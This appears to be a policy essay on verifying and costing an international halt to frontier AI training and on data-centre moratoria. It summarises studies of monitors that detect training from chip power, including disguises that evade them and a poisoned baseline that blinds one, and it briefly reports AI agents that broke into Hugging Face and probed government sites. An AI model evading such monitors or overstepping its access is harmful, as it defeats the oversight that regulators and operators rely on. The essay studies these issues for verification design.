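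A higher ceiling is easier to police, since breaking it takes a bigger and more visible cluster. But a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP doesn't constrain a developer whose next run would have been smaller, so it may work more as a limit on later models than as a halt. If training methods improve as fast as Scher and colleagues assume, a run at the strictest proposed ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, will produce as good a model in a little over six years as a run at the loosest, 10²⁷, does today.

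### Telling training from inference

At a small site, counting the chips may be enough to rule out a forbidden run. A site that serves millions of customers has more than enough chips to break any of these limits, so inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing.

Training and inference differ physically. To train a model on a token, a chip runs the model forwards, then works backwards through it to find how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, which needs only the forward pass. The chip then updates the parameters. In a large training run, thousands of chips also have to exchange their corrections at every step, often about once a second. Chips exchange much less data during inference.

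These differences show up in the electricity supply. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and non-AI work. Their software classified the work correctly 97% of the time, even for models that were not in its training data. The parameter update was especially easy to identify because the chip draws less current while it waits for its memory. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed the training by roughly 30 to 70%. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four. The fourth disguise, a light form of fine-tuning mixed with ordinary inference, was detected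 only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in current raised this to at least 98%.

Installing a probe on every chip would be a lot of work, so Rahman and Tajdari tried the counters that Nvidia already builds into its chips, which report measures such as power, temperature and memory use. By reading these counters once a second, they recognised training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87% on the hardest disguises that their software had not seen. They caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, even when they had disguised it, which is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips. However, the chip owner's software reads the counters and could report false numbers.

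In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded what permitted work looks like on a particular chip and flagged anything that looked different, so he did not have to guess how a cheat might disguise training. On one H200, his monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although one false alarm is too little data for a reliable estimate. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once.

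The recording of permitted work is easier to attack than the monitor. When Kimpson inserted 18 short stretches of training among the 340 recorded stretches that set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need control of the machine while making the recording. Kimpson's test model was tiny, with 168 million parameters.

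A single meter for the whole building would be simpler still. When thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs using a meter that took two readings a second, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Their best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model. These are good results for a cheap instrument, but all the power readings were simulated. Because the method detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, other machinery with a similar cycle would cause false alarms,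 and training in which the chips do not pause together might escape detection.

Inspectors could instead make training impractical by slowing the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that training across groups of chips needs 13.1 megabytes a second, while inference needs about 0.085. A limit of 0.125 megabytes a second would not affect inference but would slow training about a hundredfold. Loading Llama, a large open-weight model from Meta, over such a link would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours, and someone would have to monitor what went through it. Scher and Thiergart offer these numbers only as a demonstration, and a new method of training over slow connections would make them useless.

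The most thorough check is to rerun the work. The operator declares what each chip did, and inspectors repeat a random sample to see whether they get the same output. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this that sits on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. It computes a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes, the operator has to produce the matching data, and a secure facility reruns the work. If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching it:

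1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

An operator could still train a forbidden model inside the cluster, but would have trouble getting it out. This depends on guards ensuring there is no other cable, and on reruns giving the same answer. AI computations often differ slightly between runs, which leaves a little room to hide data.

Chips could eventually have built-in controls that report what they are computing or block forbidden work. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that would resist tampering by a government afraid of being caught, with weaker versions available in months. Retrofitting existing chips might take another one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, under the draft, inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips and would switch off any they could not check.

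| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and posting inspectors | Ready | The host government has to let them in |
| Current probe on each chip | Works on single chips in a laboratory | No test on a full cluster |
| The chips' own counters | Present on current Nvidia chips | Owners can falsify the readings |
| One power meter per building | Works in simulation | No measurements from a real data centre |
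| Slow links between groups of chips | Worked out on paper | The right limit changes with training methods |
| Traffic hashes and reruns | Engineers are building a small pilot | Reruns do not match exactly |
| Chips with secure built-in controls | Years away | Owners must replace or retrofit existing chips |

The pilot belongs to Amodo, a hardware firm that hosts the H200 used in both current-probe studies and has a commercial interest in the field. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a rerun system on one rack of H200s and a test site run by a start-up, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures. All the chip measurements so far come from Nvidia hardware, whereas inspectors in China would often be dealing with Huawei hardware.

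### Cases that strain the rule

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. The draft counts it as training but lets anybody use up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning uses. Within this allowance, a hospital could adapt a model to its records, and somebody else could remove a model's safety training. A compute threshold can prevent the training of a much more capable model but does little to prevent misuse of an existing one.

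Reinforcement learning is harder to count, because inference can make up most of the computation. Suppose the same model writes a trillion tokens of attempted solutions to programming problems, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Writing the attempts takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and learning from them takes 6 × 10²². The run is far above the limit of 10²³ for a finished model if both count, but legal if only the learning does. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and lists reinforcement learning as an example. The natural reading is that both count, though a developer would surely argue otherwise. Power measurements would not settle the argument, because the chips that write the attempts never update a parameter and look just like chips that serve customers. Inspectors would have to find out whether the attempts were used for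 training.

A developer could also split the work into smaller runs. The draft's limits apply to each run, and its definitions do not add up successive runs on the same model. Ten runs of just under 10²² FLOP, each starting where the last one stopped, would total almost 10²³ FLOP, and the developer would not have to report any of them. Negotiators could fix this by limiting the total training compute used on a model over its lifetime. That limit would not cover hundreds of small experiments on different models to find a better training method.

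Existing models can also write training data for new ones. If a large model writes a trillion tokens for this purpose, the computation counts as inference, which the draft does not restrict, and adds nothing to the new model's training total. Inspectors would see the data before they approved any run above 10²² FLOP. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests limiting the share of text written by AI, or which models may write it. However, methods for proving which data went into a model need more research.

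### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Most of these cases depend on what a developer was trying to do, which is easier to learn from its staff and records than from its electricity use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read code, experiment logs and internal messages, but not change anything. The companies already keep most of these records to track their research and computing. AI agents could read them and pass anything suspicious to a person.

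Inspectors with this much access could enforce far more precise rules than a FLOP limit. They could see that a batch of inference was feeding a training run, or that 50 small runs belonged to one project. They could limit how long AI agents work on AI research without supervision. They could allow further training that makes a model harder to misuse while forbidding training that makes it a better programmer. None of this needs new technology, so it could start sooner than anything that relies on secure chips.

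The obvious objection to letting inspectors read companies' code is that it would give each country's AI secrets to the other. The proposal's supporters reply that these secrets leak anyway, because researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide channels, and both governments have spies and hackers. Such leaks weaken the objection but don't remove it. Stealing a company's methods piece by piece takes time and can fail, while an inspector who may read the whole code repository gets them at once and could take them home if the pause collapsed.

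AI Frontiers also draws a parallel with the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. An inspector learns very little about how to build a warhead by counting it, but a great deal about how to build an AI model by reading a laboratory's training code. Some arms inspections were also deliberately narrow. Scher and colleagues note that under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors at former missile plants could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left, but could not go inside the plant.

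One compromise is to have software read the code and report only whether it breaks the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks this first among the ways to monitor a declared laboratory. But both governments would have to trust the reviewing model and make sure it was given all the code. For now, the methods that protect secrets best are the furthest from ready. A government in a hurry might accept losing secrets, particularly if it thought its own laboratories were behind. The leading country would have more to lose, and would still need another way to find projects outside the known laboratories.

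### Why some would restrict research too

If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, after three years it will have fallen by a factor of

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

so the ceiling would have to drop from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to block the same models. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink in proportion, from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.6. At that point governments would be regulating single chips, and before long home computers.

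The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so over three years the ceiling might have to fall only 6-fold, or nearly 150-fold. A 150-fold cut would put it below the level at which the draft starts to require approval. The study measured how well models predict text and used data up to 2023, so it misses most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited in *Verifying Restrictions*, also found that several of the most important improvements help by different amounts at small and large scales. If they help mainly in large runs, a small secret cluster will become dangerous more slowly than the threefold rate implies. The ceiling would have to keep falling in any case,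 but the figure of 27 does not deserve much weight.

Governments could avoid some of this by slowing the improvements. The draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Its technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to forbid, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

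The limits on chips would not be enough to enforce such a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites work by Peter Barnett, according to which about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100-equivalents is half of what the draft allows without monitoring, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the computation that requires a report. Researchers also need bigger experiments, which are easier to detect, to find out which ideas still work at scale.

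The 28 measures in *Verifying Restrictions* therefore cover more than chips. Eight are meant to expose secret projects, 12 to monitor declared organisations, five to check declared chips, and three to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as having leaders announce that they take violations seriously, are not really verification. The list gives most weight to whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding secret projects. The paper cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Some other measures look weak, since lie detectors are unreliable and signed statements from employees would not stop a competent government.

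One of the more promising ideas is for inspectors to check every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a new method on eight chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors there would notice that they didn't recognise the method in its code. The check fails if the team has its own large, unmonitored cluster.

AI could make the ban harder to police. At present a secret project needs skilled people, who might reveal it. Once models can do the research, the project may need only chips, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

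The case against restricting research is strong, and advocates of the restrictions concede much of it. *Verifying Restrictions* warns that governments could use the same measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Officials would also struggle to tell in advance which research is dangerous. A method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, so a cautious official could easily block safety work that the pause was meant to allow. In the United States, a ban on publishing would raise a constitutional question that the courts have never settled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

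The restrictions might also fall mainly on people who obey the law. *Verifying Restrictions* estimates that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, the ban could slow progress a good deal even if nobody were caught, because most researchers want a legal job, colleagues and a salary. The remaining research might well include the secret government projects that worry negotiators most.

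Whether limits on research are worth it depends largely on how long the pause is supposed to last. At the threefold rate, six months of progress cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 1.7, which negotiators could allow for by setting the ceiling a little lower at the start. Over four years the factor grows to about 80. A pause of a year or two could probably do without limits on research, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so they can hardly do without them.

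## What halting frontier training would cost

If frontier training halted, AI companies would keep their customers, their revenue and the very large number of chips they had planned to use for that training. The cost would depend on what they did with those chips and on how much of the expected income from AI requires models that do not exist yet. There is less good evidence on this than on verification, and nobody has measured the effects of a coordinated halt because there has never been one.

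### Where the chips would go

Spending on the forbidden training runs would stop first. The amount depends on how AI companies divide their computing between training and serving customers, and they rarely publish the split. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for customers. Only a minority of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Most of the rest went on experiments, many of which a compute threshold would allow. Since then, the share spent on serving customers has probably grown along with revenue, and total spending has certainly grown. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its future compute bill would be around $600 billion, and in July it raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn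 for compute. July's deck says 856bn*. A permanent halt would free about $86 billion of computing for every tenth of that bill meant for forbidden training.

The company would not save all of that money, because it has already bought many of the chips or signed long leases for them. It would use many of them for inference instead. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company turning customers away can use some of the freed chips immediately without cutting its prices. Other chips could go to safety work, which also needs a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly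 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored.

Once the waiting customers had what they wanted, companies would have to cut prices to fill the remaining chips. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the industry uses half its chips for frontier training and half for inference, and that a halt frees 90% of the training half. Inference capacity then rises from 50 to 95, or 1.9 times what it was. How far the price has to fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity has a constant value e, the new price as a fraction of the old one is

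1.9^(−1/e)

and revenue changes by 1.9 times that fraction.

| Elasticity | New price, % of old | New inference revenue, % of old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 53 |
| 1 | 53 | 100 |
| 2 | 73 | 138 |

Customers gain in every row, but the companies' income from inference could rise by a third or fall by half. In the top row, a company would do better to leave some chips switched off. I find the middle and bottom rows more likely than a pessimist about AI would find the top one, because programmers who run agents all day can always find more for them to do. But nobody knows the elasticity for a price cut this large.

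 Cheaper inference would in turn help existing models to spread.

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) complained that good analysis of this question was scarce, and listed what could still improve without frontier training. Developers could fine-tune existing models and write better software around them, data-centre operators could run the models more efficiently, and firms could reorganise their work to use them.

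The last item may matter most. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, argued at Harvard in September 2026 that large firms get little from a model until they have reorganised their data and given the model the context it needs. Zhao (2026), reporting on the talk in Chinese for Wallstreetcn, says he estimated that current models, as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. That would be a huge gain, but the estimate is probably too high. McCrory based it on the time that users appear to save on tasks they give to Claude. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which McCrory co-wrote, starts instead from field trials and leading firms, where the gain per task is only about a quarter of what conversations with Claude suggest.

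### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training twice in 2026, which gives a little direct evidence of the cost. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

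In late September OpenAI again halted training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had done unexpected things on federal government websites. It said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report. The halt seems to have lasted about a week. Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that it had barred frontier training runs from the internet.

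OpenAI wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but gave no sum. The idle chips alone may not have cost much. At about $31,000 for each H100, the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, a cluster of 100,000 costs $3.1 billion. If the chips last five years, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $24 million, plus some electricity. By comparison, Liu (2026), in a Chinese report for Yicai on the August halt, put OpenAI's second-quarter operating loss at $12.3 billion, or nearly $1 billion a week. OpenAI was also short of capacity by September, so it could presumably have found other uses for any chips that could safely run something else.

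The delay to new models probably cost more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the August halt would not affect the models due soon but would delay later ones. Liu puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. If a two-week halt delayed all growth at that rate by two weeks, the company would lose roughly $170 million in revenue each quarter until it caught up. This estimate is on the high side, because some of the growth comes from selling existing models to more people. It also assumes that the training would otherwise have gone well. Some online commenters suspected that a company might stop a disappointing training run and call it a safety pause, and outsiders had no way to check.

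OpenAI also stopped alone, so Anthropic, which was already growing faster, could have used the two weeks to improve its own models. Under a coordinated pause no rival would get ahead, so each company would lose less than if it stopped alone for the same time. Customers would lose more, because they could not switch to a better model from another company.

### McCluskey's estimate for shareholders

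The most detailed estimate of the cost of a longer halt is by Peter McCluskey, an investor, who published it on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in May 2026. In his scenario, governments come to see AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons in late 2027, and an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, although cheaper computing leads to more inference, which makes up some of the loss. AI progress slows fivefold, and other high-performance computing slows by 15% because regulators cannot cleanly separate it from AI research. Development resumes in 2030 under moderate regulation, at half the speed it would have had without regulation.

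On those assumptions the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 27.8% immediately. Part of the drop is panic, which McCluskey expects to pass, and after a year the index is down 17.6%.

| Sector | Value before the halt | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
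| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Rest of the index | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |

Companies outside AI recover almost completely within a year. Lower interest rates presumably help them. McCluskey expects rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one, because AI companies would borrow less during a pause. Lower rates would also help people with mortgages.

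He also reran the model with different assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Mildest fall in the S&P 500 | Worst fall |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training (25% to 80%) | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| Importance of AI to economic growth | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Growth of computing capacity | 24.1% | 30.8% |
| Strictness of regulation after the pause | 24.5% | 30.3% |
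| Length of the pause (1 to 4 years) | 27.5% | 29.6% |

The estimated cost depends a good deal on how much the industry needs new training, as one would expect, since chips freed from training can serve customers. The length of the pause hardly changes the estimate, which is odd because a four-year pause ought to do much more damage than a one-year pause. Investors might react mainly to learning that governments are willing to stop AI at all, but then the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how investors would feel. In McCluskey's revenue figures, a two-year pause cuts the AI industry's 2029 revenue from $2.43 trillion to $1.22 trillion, and the industry never catches up. The model also has no jump when training resumes, although hardware and methods would have accumulated in the meantime.

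McCluskey's program gives a plainly wrong figure for the implied loss in the value of the AI sector. It reports $839.51 trillion, while the whole stock market loses $20.02 trillion. The larger number is 7.5 times the $111.93 trillion that the program gives as the present value of all AI revenue lost up to 2040. The program seems to have multiplied a total for many years by a ratio meant for a single year's sales. This mistake does not rule out the $20 trillion fall. AI companies account for about $15.8 trillion of it, or 14% of the lost revenue, which is a believable profit margin. But the mismatch suggests that the program does not derive the market fall from its detailed revenue forecast, so the forecast supports the headline figure less than it appears to.

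The revenue forecast is very bullish. Without a pause, economic growth rises to 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue reaches $200 trillion, well above the world's output today. McCluskey presents this growth path mostly as what he thinks markets would expect by 2028. If investors expected less from AI, they would have less to lose from a halt. He also declines to say exactly what his pause would forbid. It would restrict data centres above a certain power, which could limit inference as well as training, so a halt to frontier training alone might be cheaper.

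McCluskey has financial interests both for and against a pause. The memory-chip maker Micron made up about a third of his net worth, and he owned shares in several other companies that depend on AI. He was also selling some of his AI shares each week and betting on prediction markets that a pause would happen, and he has given money to groups preparing for one. None of this shows that he biased his estimate, and he published the code, but the estimate is one investor's judgement worked out in detail.

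### The share prices of 14 September 2026

Investors sold chip shares on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development and the heads of rival companies backed him. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Nvidia fell more than 3% that morning and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a common measure of chip shares, fell almost 6%, while Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, and Amazon fell about 1.6%. Abroad, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix closed down more than 6% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10%, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026). ASML fell more than 5% in early trading.

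Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. He argued that if AI stops improving quickly, the hyperscalers can stop building data centres and collect the income from those they already own. Their capital spending would fall while their revenue kept growing. Amazon did something similar when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic. Nvidia cannot do this, because its revenue comes from the hyperscalers' spending.

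This fits McCluskey's ranking of chipmakers below hyperscalers, but not his forecast that both would fall steeply. If the whole 6% fall in chip shares came from fear of a halt that would cut their value by 56%, then investors raised their estimate of the chance of such a halt by about 11 percentage points. On McCluskey's figures, the same change should have cut the hyperscalers' value by nearly 4%, but three of the four rose.

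Other news that morning makes the comparison less reliable. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors feared another rise in interest rates. Chip shares tend to swing more than the rest of the market, so some of their fall may have had nothing to do with AI policy. But bad economic news doesn't easily explain why Alphabet and Microsoft rose. Another analyst, Dan Ives, gave a different explanation, that Meta and other developers could catch up while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. If so, their shares rose because investors expected only some companies to slow down, and a coordinated pause would remove that advantage.

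The direction of these price movements is therefore more informative than their size. Luria doubted that the companies would slow down, since none had announced a moratorium on training, and President Trump publicly rejected new controls the same day. Investors were reacting to a proposal that might never be carried out. A treaty with inspectors would be much bigger news, and it could frighten them for reasons that a call for voluntary restraint did not. The US prices also come from a single morning, before anyone could have worked out the consequences.

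### How much growth depends on better models

Besides the losses to company owners, which share prices measure, the rest of society would lose whatever better models would have produced during the halt. Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, set out three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. They did not study a pause or assign probabilities to the scenarios, but the range gives a rough upper limit on what a halt could cost by then.

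In the modest scenario, AI makes the economy 1.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. The gain is 8.3% in the substantial scenario and 32.4% in the extreme one, where the economy is growing by 15.4% a year. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives annual output in January 2030 as $33.56 trillion without AI, and $34.10 trillion, $36.34 trillion and $44.44 trillion in the three scenarios. AI therefore adds between $0.5 trillion and $10.9 trillion a year. A halt to frontier training would cost less than that, because existing models would supply part of the gain.

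How large a part depends mostly on three numbers in the model: the share of work tasks that AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much more productive it makes them. In mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of tasks and people used it for those tasks about 10% of the time, so it had changed only 1.4% of the work in the economy, and existing models had plenty of room to spread. By 2030 the share of work that AI has changed reaches 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario.

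Across the three scenarios, the gain in output is roughly proportional to the product of those three numbers. This allows a rough estimate of the gain if a halt had frozen AI's reach and its productivity gain per task at their mid-2026 levels, while use kept spreading as fast as in each scenario.

| Scenario | Gain by 2030 with better models | Gain with mid-2026 models only | Lost to the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
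| Modest | 1.6% | About 1% | About 0.5 points |
| Substantial | 8.3% | About 3% | About 5 points |
| Extreme | 32.4% | About 5% | About 27 points |

This estimate implies that people who expect little from AI should consider a halt cheap, while those who expect the extreme scenario should consider it enormously expensive. The second group may also be more worried about what the models could do. McCluskey's forecast of 30% growth is much closer to the extreme scenario than the others, which helps explain why he estimates such large losses.

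The estimate probably exaggerates the loss in one respect, because the 14% figure is based on what people already used Claude for in late 2025, and existing models can surely do some tasks that nobody has tried them on. Cheaper inference would also help more people use these models. On the other hand, some firms might lose interest in AI if it stopped improving. A halt that began in 2028 would cost less by 2030, because developers would have had another year and a half to improve their models. The cost would keep growing after that, since Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027.

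Their own results also depend on how easily the economy can add chips, buildings and other capital. The gain in the extreme scenario ranges from 21.3% to 43.3% as they vary that assumption. They leave out robotics and the value of AI that people use at home. Faster science adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030 in every scenario, which they call a likely lower bound, so a two-year delay to a medical discovery would barely change their estimates. They also leave out catastrophic risks, so the model cannot show whether a halt would be worth its cost.

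The losses would fall unevenly. In the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Their income is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while total labour income is 0.5% higher. Wages for work that AI does not directly affect, such as building and electrical work, are 34% higher. But wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5% lower, and nearly 18% of those workers are unemployed. A halt that prevented this scenario would cost shareholders and electricians a great deal, while many office workers would be better off, at least until training resumed.

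## Halting data-centre construction: the rule and how to check it

A data centre is much harder to hide than a training run, which is the main reason to consider halting construction rather than training. Construction is a long process, and a government could halt it at any of five stages.

| What stops | What can still go on | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for new sites | Work on every site that already has a permit | Planning records |
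| Building work | Filling finished buildings with chips | Satellite pictures and site visits |
| Grid connections | Sites that generate their own power | The grid operator's records |
| Installing chips | Putting up empty buildings, ready for later | Inspectors inside the buildings |
| Making chips | Installing chips that already exist | Inspectors at a small number of factories |

A halt to permits takes effect slowly, because builders can carry on for a year or two at sites that already have them. A halt to grid connections encourages builders to generate their own power. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, ran much of its first Memphis site on gas turbines while it waited for a grid connection. The last two options come closest to limiting computing capacity, but inspectors have to enter the buildings to check them, which removes part of the advantage that a construction halt has over a training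 halt.

### The rules that exist

The most ambitious American proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres on the day it became law. The moratorium has no fixed end date and would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, spreading the gains from AI to workers, and ensuring that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. Affected communities could veto new sites, and the builders could receive no subsidies.

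The Secretary of Energy could enforce the ban with subpoenas, inspections and conditions on future permits. The bill sets no fine or prison term. A court could presumably order a builder to stop, but the Secretary's powers would do little to deter a company that expected to earn billions from a new site.

The bill has made little progress since Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 25 March and it went to the Commerce Committee. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, lists nine cosponsors for the House version, which she introduced on 24 June. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Unless it passes, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce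 it.

New York has a narrow rule in force. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order does not affect local permits, so a large project that needs no discretionary state permit may be able to go ahead (*Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt.

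Hochul has described the pause as lasting about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline and runs until another state department finishes an environmental study, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). By 12 February 2027, that department must also publish a paper on connecting very large electricity users. The state legislature had already passed a stricter one-year halt on 4 June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision in September, Hughes (2026) reported in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. Maine nearly adopted a moratorium before New York did, but its governor vetoed the measure, which would have blocked a project in a town where a mill had closed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)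 reported.

The strongest restrictions are local. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). That count includes advisory votes and refusals to rezone land. Only 20 of the measures banned or paused construction: five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria, all three in Maine. Eleven of the 17 bans were in Ohio. Councils have also acted without a public vote. Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, has extended its moratorium to 30 June 2027, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

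Hardly any of this was meant to slow AI. Hochul's stated concerns were utility bills, water and noise (King 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney 2026) attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz 2026) adds land use and the economic effects of AI. The exception is the federal bill, which *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Bernie Sanders's office) presents as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity, although several of the bill's conditions for ending the pause are about electricity, subsidies and union jobs.

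What counts as success depends on the aim, and some aims can be met without slowing AI. A town worried about its water succeeds if the data centre goes to the next county, and a state worried about power prices can let a developer build if the developer also pays for a power station.

### A half-built site, an old factory and a weapons laboratory

Trenton, Ohio, is already arguing about what to do with a site where work has begun. About 80% of its voters chose to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. The property company Prologis had already started on one of 250 megawatts, with permits from the city, and it sued on 12 November. It argues that the city cannot apply the new rule to a project that has its permits and on which it has spent more than $42 million, according to Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. Prologis calls the project "substantially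 constructed". At the industry's rough figure of $10 million a megawatt before chips, though, a site that size costs about $2.5 billion, so Prologis had spent less than 2%. (Its own share would be smaller if a tenant pays for the electrical equipment.)

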